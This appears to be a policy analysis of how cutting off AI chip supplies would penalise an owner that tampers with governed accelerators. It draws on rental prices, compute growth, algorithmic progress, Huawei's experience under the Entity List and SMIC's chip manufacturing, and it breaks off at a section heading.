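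| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | Spot | $2.75 |
| October 2026 | Transaction index | $2.74 |

The types of price are not directly comparable, and advertised prices are higher still, with a median of $3.53 in mid-October. But prices for one-year contracts alone rose 38% in five months. A100s have also held their value fairly well. Amazon's cloud service charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and six years later they rented for $1.02 to $1.58, an average fall of about 18% a year. A100 rents rose during 2026, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Across all the chip models the firm tracked, rents were 9% to 143% higher than if they had declined evenly over six years.

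Scarcity is the most likely explanation. Much better accelerators were on sale throughout 2026, and rents for old ones should have kept falling if buyers could have had as many new ones as they wanted. Instead, on-demand capacity sold out and customers took whatever was available. In August CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

Prices that depend on a shortage can also drop when it eases. In late November, Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%. It was also offering H200s, an improved version of the H100, at about $5 an hour when the going rate was $6.53. A price cut by one company is weak evidence, but a longer slump in rents for newer chips would presumably lower A100 and H100 rents too.

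Prices in China better show what old chips are worth where new ones are hard to get. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* records a September 2026 quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server. In July 2025, Chinese traders were asking a little over 3 million yuan for a server with eight B200s, which are a generation newer. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that in October 2026 a Chinese provider offered 128 H100 servers on a five-year lease at 84,000 yuan a month each. These are asking prices, and nobody had yet signed the lease, but the provider evidently expected a customer to want H100s until late 2031, nine years after the chip's release.

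A cutoff would make the chips an owner already holds more valuable to it, because it couldn't replace them. High rents increase what those chips earn, but they also increase what the owner would have earned from each new chip it can't buy, so they don't necessarily weaken the threat of a cutoff. If rents rise faster than the price of new chips, the owner has more to lose.

### When an old chip is not worth its electricity

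An owner should keep a chip running as long as an hour of its work is worth more than the hourly costs saved by switching it off. Zeoli puts those costs for an A100 at $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation (rented data-centre space with cooling and a power supply), or $0.41 in total. A typical rent in 2026 was about $1.30 an hour. At that rent, electricity would have to cost about 19 times as much before the A100 ran at a loss.

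The margin will shrink if rents start falling again. At the earlier average of 18% a year, rents would take nearly six years to fall from $1.30 to $0.41, when the first A100s would be about 12 years old. An owner with its own building and no other use for the space saves only the $0.05 cost of power by switching a chip off. At the same rate of decline, rents would take more than 16 years to fall below that, so the chip would probably wear out first.

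Owners often retire chips much earlier than this because new ones need the electricity. Suppose a new chip uses as much power and space as two A100s, costs $0.82 an hour to run and earns $5 an hour. If $2 of that goes towards its purchase price, its profit is $2.18 an hour, while the two A100s together make $1.78. An owner with limited power would do better to replace the A100s, even though they are still profitable. After a cutoff, the owner can't buy the new chip, so it keeps running the A100s.

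A state pursuing security may run its chips even at a commercial loss. At Zeoli's rates, running 10,000 A100s all year costs about $36 million, including only about $4 million for power. That is a small expense by the standards of a defence budget, so a government that wants the chips for intelligence work or weapons research, and can't buy or rent others, has little reason to care what they would earn on the rental market. A shortage of electricity could still force it to choose which chips to run. Shanghai Metals Market describes power supply as a key constraint on China's expansion of computing, and a state short of power would switch off its least efficient chips first, provided it had better ones to use the power.

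## How fast a frozen stock falls behind

A frozen stock can lose most of its share of the world's computing power as other owners keep buying chips. Its owner's AI can still get better every year, because researchers keep finding algorithms that need less computation for the same result, and many of those algorithms run on old chips. The harm from a cutoff therefore depends on whether the owner has to keep up with rivals or only has to reach a certain level of ability.

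### The owner's share of world computing power

If an owner starts with a share *s* of the world's AI computing power, a fraction *f* of its chips fails each year, and the world total grows by a factor *g* each year, then its share after *t* years is

*s* × (1 − *f*)^*t* ÷ *g*^*t*

Suppose 10% of an owner's chips fail each year while the world's total computing power triples annually. After two years the owner still has 81% of its chips, but the world has nine times as much computing power, so the owner's share is 9% of what it was. An owner that began with 5% of the world total would have 0.45%. Chip failures account for little of this decline, since the share would have fallen to 11% of its starting value without them.

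So the important number is *g*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. By this measure, the total sold worldwide roughly tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 20% to 40% of that total was not yet running at the end of the year.

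Growth has probably slowed a little since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year, down from about six-fold in 2023. Those figures are for sales, not the installed total, but if sales grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too, because recent sales make up most of it. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year. Sales growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI doesn't find the slowdown statistically significant and suggests it may only be a lull between chip generations.

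The table shows how much of its original share an owner keeps. The second and third rows assume that 2% of chips fail each year, the midpoint of the 1% to 3% range that seems reasonable for heavily used chips.

| Assumption | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total triples, 10% of chips fail | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| World total grows 2.6-fold, 2% fail | 38% | 14% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
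| Spending on chips stops growing after 2026, 2% fail | 51% | 29% | 18% | 7% |

In the second row, the owner loses half its share in under nine months. The third row assumes that the investment boom ends and yearly spending stays at its 2026 level, while each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2023. The owner then falls behind much more slowly, but still loses most of its share within two years.

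The leading AI companies have been growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A company that had matched OpenAI in 2023 and then bought nothing would have had 6% of OpenAI's capacity two years later. The leading companies can't outgrow the world total indefinitely, because doing so means taking a larger share of it each year. In an Epoch AI illustration, two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would be using about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

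### Better chips or more chips

Belfield expects chips to go out of date within "years or even months", but for a single chip, "years" is more accurate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) is the most detailed record, and finds that from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, a three-year-old chip does arithmetic at about 23% of the speed of a new one and moves data at about 54%. The speed of moving data matters a lot for running language models, because the chips often spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating.

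Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An owner cut off just before a new generation therefore falls much further behind in the first year than one cut off just after it.

Rivals' growing spending accounts for more of the decline in share than improvements in chips do. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, spending must be growing by about 74% a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending at a similar rate, 70% a year. A frozen stock would therefore fall behind quickly even if chips stopped improving.

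Buying chips early to stockpile them is moderately expensive. A dollar spent a year early buys about 33% less computing power than it would a year later, which is close to the 30% loss of value assumed earlier for stored chips. The main difficulty is the number of chips needed. In the earlier example, the owner wanted the same 100 units every year, so a modest reserve could cover the gap. An owner that holds 100 units and wants to keep its share of a world total growing 2.6-fold a year needs 260 units after one year and 676 after two. To keep its share through a two-year cutoff, it would have to own nearly seven times its normal stock before the cutoff began. Inspectors would probably notice, and the owner might not find enough sellers in a market as short of chips as that of 2026.

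Growth also changes which years of a cutoff hurt most. With constant purchases, the first year caused the largest loss. If the owner would have raised its spending by 74% a year, each missed year adds a larger loss than the one before, even after discounting at 20% a year. An owner in a race therefore has more to fear from a long cutoff than the earlier example implied, if it believes suppliers will maintain the cutoff.

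### Training and running models

The largest training runs have grown faster still. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to six-fold. Developers have used more chips at once and trained for longer, as well as using better chips. At that rate, an owner that could match the largest run in 90 days when the cutoff began would need 450 days to match the largest run a year later, and more than six years to match the largest run two years later. So it can probably keep competing to train the biggest models for about a year.

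Companies need computing power to run models as well as to train them. Much of the recent growth in demand comes from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and process a great deal of text. The same November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. By that measure, a frozen stock with 2% failures would keep 21% of its original share after one year, rather than 38%.

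That is surprising if memory improves so slowly. One likely explanation is that newer systems link many accelerators closely enough to divide a large model among them, which speeds up this kind of work without improving any single chip much. Better software presumably helps too, and owners of old chips could use some of it. Even so, counting H100-equivalents probably understates how far an older stock has fallen behind for running agents.

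Falling behind is expensive for a company that sells AI services. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that demand for AI text processing was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to turn customers away or offer them smaller models while its competitors expanded.

### What better algorithms add

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the owner in the first example can use the gains, it has 0.81 × 9, or about 7.3, times as much effective compute after two years, despite losing 19% of its chips. Its share of effective compute still falls to 9% of what it was, because rivals benefit from the same algorithms. If only the rivals get them, its share falls to 1% of what it was.

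Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An owner with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 145 days to perform that many. If the compute needed for the same capability fell to a third each year, and 2% of the chips failed each year, the owner could train an equally capable model in about 49 days a year later, and in about 17 days the year after.

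The three-fold figure is disputed. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. Ho's group fitted a statistical model that separated the effects of size and training data from the effect of time. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell roughly three-fold a year. The range was wide, from five months (a 5.3-fold annual gain) to 14 months (1.8-fold).

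*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given score falls about six-fold a year. It put the results of many tests on one scale and compared how much computation models from different years needed for the same score. Aaron Scher got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the training computation needed to reach it, and measured how fast that low fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose was 60-fold. Scher warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

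These estimates partly measure different things. The three-fold figure covers only the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and only up to 2023. The higher estimates include the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason, where developers have since made large gains. Scher also measured how little computing power developers need to match an ability that others have already achieved. This is easier than achieving it first, partly because developers can train their model on a stronger model's answers.

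Prices provide an indirect check on these estimates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to ten-fold a year for frontier models. Removing the 49% yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar leaves a 3.4- to 6.7-fold fall. Competition and thinner profit margins could explain part of that fall, and it concerns running models rather than training them. But it is nearer to the two lower estimates, and it implies that a frozen stock of chips could do several times as much work of the same quality each year as it did the year before.

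### Whether a cut-off owner gets the gains

An owner that can't buy chips can still use published research. But leading AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so publications alone would leave the owner some way behind. A constant delay in getting new methods lowers the owner's effective compute without slowing its growth. If better methods triple effective compute each year and reach the owner six months late, the owner has 58% of the effective compute it would have with immediate access.

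Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and run, are probably the most useful source. They already incorporate better algorithms, so the owner doesn't have to train anything. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. For hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An owner with enough chips to run these models could therefore stay within about half a year of the frontier in quality, but would fall further behind in the number of copies it could run.

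How fast a frozen stock of chips falls behind depends on who has been cut off. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If suppliers cut off a single Chinese company, it could still download models from other Chinese companies. If they stopped selling to the whole country, they would also slow down the developers of those models. American developers might publish replacements, but they could also stop publishing their strongest models.

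The owner can also do its own research. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. But testing new ideas takes chips, and a frozen stock has to cover those tests as well as training runs and customers. Some gains also require new hardware. For example, Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. The H100 has no built-in support for this, so an owner of H100s would get less out of methods designed around 4-bit arithmetic.

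A competent owner seems likely to capture most of the gains, with some delay. Its AI would then keep improving after a cutoff under any of the three estimates, because even the lowest estimated gain far outweighs the loss from a few percent of chips failing.

### Keeping up and reaching a threshold

Customers compare a company's model with the others on offer today, so a model that would have led the market two years ago may sell poorly. Belfield claims that a stockpile would not last long, but only for companies that want to compete at the frontier. He is right about companies competing for market share, though more because their rivals keep buying chips than because the stockpiled chips become obsolete.

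Military balance is also relative, but to a particular opponent. A state competing with the United States would fall behind at roughly the rates in the table, while a state whose main enemy owns few accelerators could stay ahead for years with the chips it has.

Other goals only require a model to reach a fixed level of capability. A government may want a model that can search its citizens' messages for signs of dissent, or a group may want one that can guide it through making a dangerous pathogen. Once the owner has a model that is good enough, it can still use that model for its goal after somebody else builds a better one. If the owner's present chips can already train such a model, a cutoff comes too late to stop it.

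If they can't, a cutoff may only delay it. Suppose the owner needs ten times its present effective compute to train a model with the ability it wants. The table compares an owner whose stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year with one whose stock is frozen and has 2% failures. It assumes both can use every algorithmic gain immediately.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Months needed with continued purchases | Months needed after a cutoff |
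|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13.5 | 25.6 |
| 6-fold | 10.1 | 15.6 |
| 16-fold | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 60-fold | 5.5 | 6.8 |

At three-fold a year, the cutoff delays the owner by about a year, which could be a serious loss. At 60-fold, it delays the owner by little more than a month. Belfield's premise fails for this kind of owner, because a stockpile becomes more useful every year. The higher estimates are also more relevant if somebody else already has the ability, since they measure how quickly the computing power needed to catch up falls.

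Better algorithms also make the tampering harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that more actors will be able to break an AI agreement as the computing power needed for dangerous abilities falls. The same trend means each offender needs fewer altered chips. If a forbidden training run takes 3,000 chips now and algorithms improve three-fold a year, it will take 1,000 next year and about 333 the year after. By then, inspectors who examine one chip in a thousand would have a 28% chance of finding an altered one, compared with 95% now.

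Running a model can be an obstacle even when training it is not. A single copy of a large model may need only one or a few servers, which is enough to answer a small group's questions about pathogens. Reading a whole country's messages takes far more servers, and an owner with too few chips would have to wait until models needed less computing power to run. But the amount of work is roughly fixed, so efficiency gains of 3.4- to 6.7-fold a year would soon reduce the number of chips needed.

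Some thresholds also rise over time. A model that can break into most networks today may find far fewer weaknesses in two years, after defenders have used better models to repair their software. An owner interested in hacking therefore has to keep improving its models to stay as effective, so a cutoff hurts it more than it would hurt an owner whose threshold stays fixed.

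## What the Entity List cost Huawei, and how it recovered

No supplier has yet cut off an owner for tampering with governed chips, so evidence about the size of the penalty has to come from other cases. The closest large case is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips made abroad. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021 but was almost back to its peak by 2025.

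BIS acted against Huawei over alleged sanctions violations and national security, not chip tampering, so the case shows how much a cutoff can harm a company but not whether the threat of one deters anyone. Huawei also depended mainly on phone and network chips, and it used up its stock as it sold products. A data-centre owner can keep using the accelerators it already has, so a cutoff should hurt it later than it would a phone maker.

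### The listing of May 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites a 13-count American indictment, including a charge that Huawei knowingly supplied American goods and services to Iran without permission. No court had ruled on the charges, but a listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests.

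From then on, exporters needed a licence to send Huawei anything subject to American export rules, and BIS would normally refuse. But those rules covered only some of what Huawei bought. They applied to American products, foreign products with more than a certain share of controlled American content, and a limited class of foreign products made directly with American technology. The last group was mostly military, space and other goods controlled for national security reasons. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, was also on the list, but TSMC could still make HiSilicon's phone processors in Taiwan, even with American machines.

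BIS also softened the listing four days later by issuing a 90-day temporary general licence, which let companies keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones. It renewed the licence several times, the last time until 13 August 2020. The licence mainly helped Huawei's customers, who needed time to find other suppliers. When BIS asked for comments, all 13 companies and trade associations that replied supported the licence, and some commenters said as many as a quarter of rural American carriers were running Huawei equipment.

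The first step still deprived Huawei of Google's services and some essential components, according to *Del veto en smartphones al renacimiento en IA*, an article in the Mexican business magazine Expansión. But its revenue grew 19% in 2019, as fast as the year before, and another 4% in 2020, to a record CNY891 billion.

### The two rules of 2020

On 15 May 2020 BIS extended its control to foreign factories. The new rule, printed in the Federal Register as *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), required a licence for a foreign-made chip if Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed it and either the design work or the factory relied on certain American technology. A factory relied on that technology if any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, came from it. TSMC's factories used such equipment, so TSMC could no longer make HiSilicon's chips without a licence.

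Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September, which gave Huawei four months to collect what it had ordered. One company asked BIS to allow six months, but BIS refused, saying it had consulted many producers about the time they needed.

The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still have bought standard processors designed by other companies. BIS closed this gap on 17 August with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which covers chips made with American technology, whoever designed them, if Huawei will buy them, use them or put them into its products. BIS also added 38 affiliates to the list, over half of them cloud-computing businesses, and ended the temporary licence except for work on security flaws.

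BIS would consider licence applications case by case only for goods that supported nothing newer than 4G. Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, obtained a licence that autumn to sell Huawei 4G processors, so Huawei could keep making phones, but not ones that could compete with the best 5G models.

The first step had stopped American companies from selling to Huawei, and the second extended the ban to almost anyone who made chips with American tools. A cutoff of accelerators would also have to cover chip factories. If Nvidia alone refused to sell, an owner with enough money could design its own chip and ask TSMC to make it.

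It is also hard for a company to get off the Entity List, because the committee in charge adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. This makes it more believable that a cutoff will last, but it gives a listed company less reason to change its behaviour than an offender would have under Belfield's proposed agreement.

### Lost sales

The table gives Huawei's results in billions of yuan. The totals and profits come from its *2021 Annual Report*, *2024 Annual Report* and 2026 announcement of the 2025 results. Consumer revenue is mostly from phones. The 2023 consumer figure is calculated from the 38.3% growth that DIGITIMES reporter Li gives for 2024. The 2025 consumer figure is from eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* (2026).

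| Year | Total revenue | Consumer revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 467.3 | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 482.9 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 214.5 | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 245.1 | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 339.0 | 62.6 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 344.5 | 68.0 |

Huawei's revenue fell by CNY255 billion, or 29%, in 2021, and its consumer business accounted for about 94% of the drop. Expansión puts the loss at around $30 billion a year in the worst period, but the 2021 drop was closer to $40 billion at the exchange rate Huawei used in that year's accounts.

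Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Honor was losing access to chips as part of Huawei, but could buy them again under new owners. The revenue Huawei lost by selling Honor is therefore a cost of the cutoff, though Huawei received money for the business. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, including Honor's, and about 35 million in 2021, excluding Honor's.

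Huawei's net profit is a poor measure of the damage. Sales of businesses helped produce the record profit of 2021, and Mobile World Live (2025) attributes part of the 2023 profit to a one-off gain from the Honor sale. The 2022 results are more informative. Net profit was 45% lower than in 2020, and operating cash flow was CNY18 billion, compared with CNY91 billion in 2019.

The total cost depends on what Huawei would have earned without the cutoff. If revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, Huawei would have taken in about CNY730 billion more from 2021 to 2025, or roughly ten months of 2020 revenue. If revenue had grown by 5% a year, the shortfall would be about CNY1.4 trillion. Revenue in 2025 was still CNY257 billion below that growth path. Huawei had been growing by almost 20% a year before the 2020 rules, but few companies of its size can keep that up, so 5% seems a more reasonable guess.

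These figures are sales, but the loss *L* in the deterrence calculation should count only the value left after costs. Huawei's operating margin was 9.1% in 2019 and 8.1% in 2020. At those margins, CNY730 billion of sales would have produced CNY59 billion to CNY66 billion in profit, slightly less than its operating profit in a normal year. The true loss was probably much larger, because Huawei kept paying for research and other fixed costs while its sales fell.

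### How far the stockpile went

Huawei had a year to prepare between being added to the Entity List and the first 2020 rule, and then four months of final deliveries. It bought heavily in that time. Its cash from operations fell by 61% in 2020 even though profit rose slightly, as you would expect if it was building up inventory. Other spending may also have contributed.

Huawei's stock of advanced phone processors reportedly ran out in the third quarter of 2022, two years after TSMC's last deliveries. It lasted that long only because Huawei was selling far fewer phones. A year's supply at the 2021 rate of 35 million phones would have lasted less than two months at the 2019 rate. The stockpile kept Huawei in the market for expensive phones until it could find another source, but the company's consumer revenue still halved.

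Network equipment did much better. In its 2021 report, Huawei described sales to telephone carriers as stable and claimed uninterrupted deliveries and service. This was probably because a carrier needs far fewer base stations than its customers need phones, so the same number of stockpiled chips lasts much longer.

Huawei's stockpile only had to support roughly the same kind of product from year to year, while an AI developer's stockpile would also have to keep pace with its rivals' chip purchases.

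### Recovery

In 2023, three years after TSMC stopped supplying it, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer. Huawei's consumer revenue rose by 38% in 2024, and in 2025 it was again the top seller of phones in China, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by eNCA. An IDC analyst told Fortune (2025) that Huawei "has adapted" to the sanctions.

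Huawei's consumer revenue in 2025 was still 29% below its 2020 level, while revenue from its other businesses was 31% higher, at about CNY536 billion. Some of that growth came from new businesses. The fastest-growing of these supplies parts and software to carmakers, and its revenue rose by 72% in 2025 to CNY45 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*. Cloud computing revenue fell that year, as Pan and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters. About 70% of Huawei's revenue now comes from China.

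Huawei's leaders treated the cutoff as a threat to the company's existence. "Our fight to survive isn't over yet," Guo Ping, one of its rotating chairmen, wrote in its 2021 annual report. He said Huawei had set up backup suppliers at several points in its supply chain. He also described coping with weaker parts by improving whole systems instead of trying to make the best individual components. Companies write annual reports partly to reassure customers, but Huawei's later products, which link large numbers of AI chips together, are consistent with that plan.

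Guo also wrote that Huawei invests more in the future as things get harder. In 2021 it spent CNY142.7 billion on research. This was 22.4% of revenue, the highest share in ten years, but much of the increase in that share came from a fall in revenue. The same amount would have been 16% of 2020 revenue. More impressively, spending then rose to CNY179.7 billion in 2024 and CNY192.3 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2021.

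Few companies could have afforded this. Huawei held CNY371 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2019, and more two years later. Expansión reports that the Chinese government also supported Huawei's move into chipmaking. A smaller company without that support might have had to cut its research or gone bankrupt before a domestic manufacturer could help. Huawei's recovery is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary data-centre owner would recover, but better evidence that a national champion or a government would.

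### Chips from TSMC through an intermediary

Huawei also obtained chips from TSMC, which was supposed to have stopped supplying it. In late 2024, investigators who took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. Press reports named the Chinese chip designer Sophgo as the customer that ordered the dies. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

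Lin and Harithas describe the weakness behind the case in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A listed company could order chips through a shell company or another design firm, which then misdescribed the chip to the manufacturer. TSMC had trouble checking such a customer's claims about a design's performance and finding out where the finished chips went.

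Estimates reported in 2025 put the number of dies at two to three million. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI accelerator at the time, uses two dies, so these would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators if every die worked and Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory. Even the lower figure is too large to dismiss as ordinary leakage. The dies also came through the part of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, where a cutoff should be easiest to enforce.

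BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes manufacturers treat advanced processors as controlled until an approved designer or packaging company has confirmed their performance. Since Chinese companies cannot become approved designers, the same scheme should be harder to repeat. But Lin and Harithas doubt that BIS has the capacity to enforce its new rules fully. The dies Huawei had already received could also keep working for years.

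### Severe punishment or a stronger rival

The figures support either the view that the cutoff caused Huawei years of severe loss or the view that it pushed Huawei into building what it used to buy, and so created a stronger Chinese competitor. Amber Liu of the research firm Canalys takes a position close to the second view in Expansión, arguing that Huawei's return to expensive phones shows that sanctions could not destroy a state-backed giant.

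A penalty can deter without destroying the offender if the loss is large enough, and Huawei's loss was large and came early. If revenue would otherwise have stayed at its 2020 level, about 95% of the shortfall fell in the first three years, so the recovery of 2024 and 2025 did little to reduce the penalty. The prospect of three such years should frighten a company that depends on a steady supply of new chips.

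The second reading is stronger for AI accelerators than for phones. Paul Triolo, an analyst of technology and geopolitics, points out in Expansión that American restrictions gave Huawei a captive market in China, where it can sell much of the AI hardware it makes. Huawei gained these customers mainly because of the later controls on selling Nvidia's best chips to China as a whole, not because of the Entity List, which kept chips from Huawei itself.

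Cutting off a whole country would have the same effect, but a cutoff aimed at one company that had tampered with its chips probably would not, because its domestic competitors could still buy from Nvidia. The 2020 rules did contribute, though. Huawei was already designing its own chips before 2019, but it had little reason to pay for Chinese manufacturing while TSMC would make them better. Once Huawei lost access to TSMC, it became a large and demanding customer for SMIC, and some of what SMIC learned from making phone processors presumably helped it make AI chips.

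A similar cutoff would threaten a Chinese company less today. In 2020 Huawei had to help develop a domestic source of chips before it could use one, whereas a company cut off now could order Ascend accelerators from Huawei. Those may be worse than the chips they replace and in short supply, and SMIC still cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Brady Wang of Counterpoint Research expects China to narrow the gap in the short term but remain behind the most advanced manufacturers.

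## How far SMIC and Huawei have replaced foreign AI chips

China now makes AI accelerators in large numbers, but together they provide little computing power by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% of Nvidia's output in computing power. Huawei also has more orders than it can fill, so a Chinese company that lost access to Nvidia would have to compete with other Chinese companies for Ascend chips.

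### Making fine circuits with older machines

SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI chips without the most advanced equipment. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine to SMIC because the Dutch government withheld the export licence. But SMIC could still buy many older machines that also make ordinary chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that ASML's NXT:1980 machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips and that ASML could still ship them to China, even to some SMIC sites.

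These machines print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while SMIC's machines use deep-ultraviolet light at 193. A single exposure with deep-ultraviolet light can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart at best, but the densest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart. (The "7" is the name of a generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip.) The factory gets around this by printing the pattern in two halves:

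1. It prints every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and etches those lines into a hard layer on the wafer.
2. It applies a fresh coating and prints the missing lines with a second mask, shifted by 40 nanometres.
3. It etches the second set into the same layer, which now has lines 40 nanometres apart.
4. It uses that layer as a stencil to etch the circuit underneath.

Another method needs only one mask for the lines. The factory prints temporary lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. When it dissolves the temporary lines, two thin walls remain where each one stood, so there are twice as many lines. Repeating the process doubles the number again. The factory still needs further masks to cut the lines where the circuit has gaps.

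Every extra round ties up expensive machines for longer and adds a chance of error, since a second pattern that is a few nanometres out of place can ruin the chip. If each critical step succeeds 99% of the time, 82% of chips survive a process with 20 such steps, and 67% survive one with 40. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, while TSMC takes about three months to make similar chips.

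Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, which is probably why it chose them.

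Repeated patterning has helped SMIC make much more advanced chips, but the company still trails the leading chipmakers. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until at least 2030.

Estimates of how many such wafers SMIC can process differ. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase capacity five-fold to 100,000 a month over two years, which implies a starting point of only 20,000, and to reach half a million by 2030. SMIC's published results cover every kind of chip, so they can't show which estimate is right. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges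 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but AI chips are a small part of that.

Even the lower figures for wafer capacity are probably enough for Huawei's present output. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of the dies work and each Ascend chip needs two, one wafer yields about 25 chips, so making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month. At a third of that yield, it would take 15,000. Memory must therefore be the limit on Huawei's output in 2026, rather than wafer capacity.

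### Ascend output since 2024

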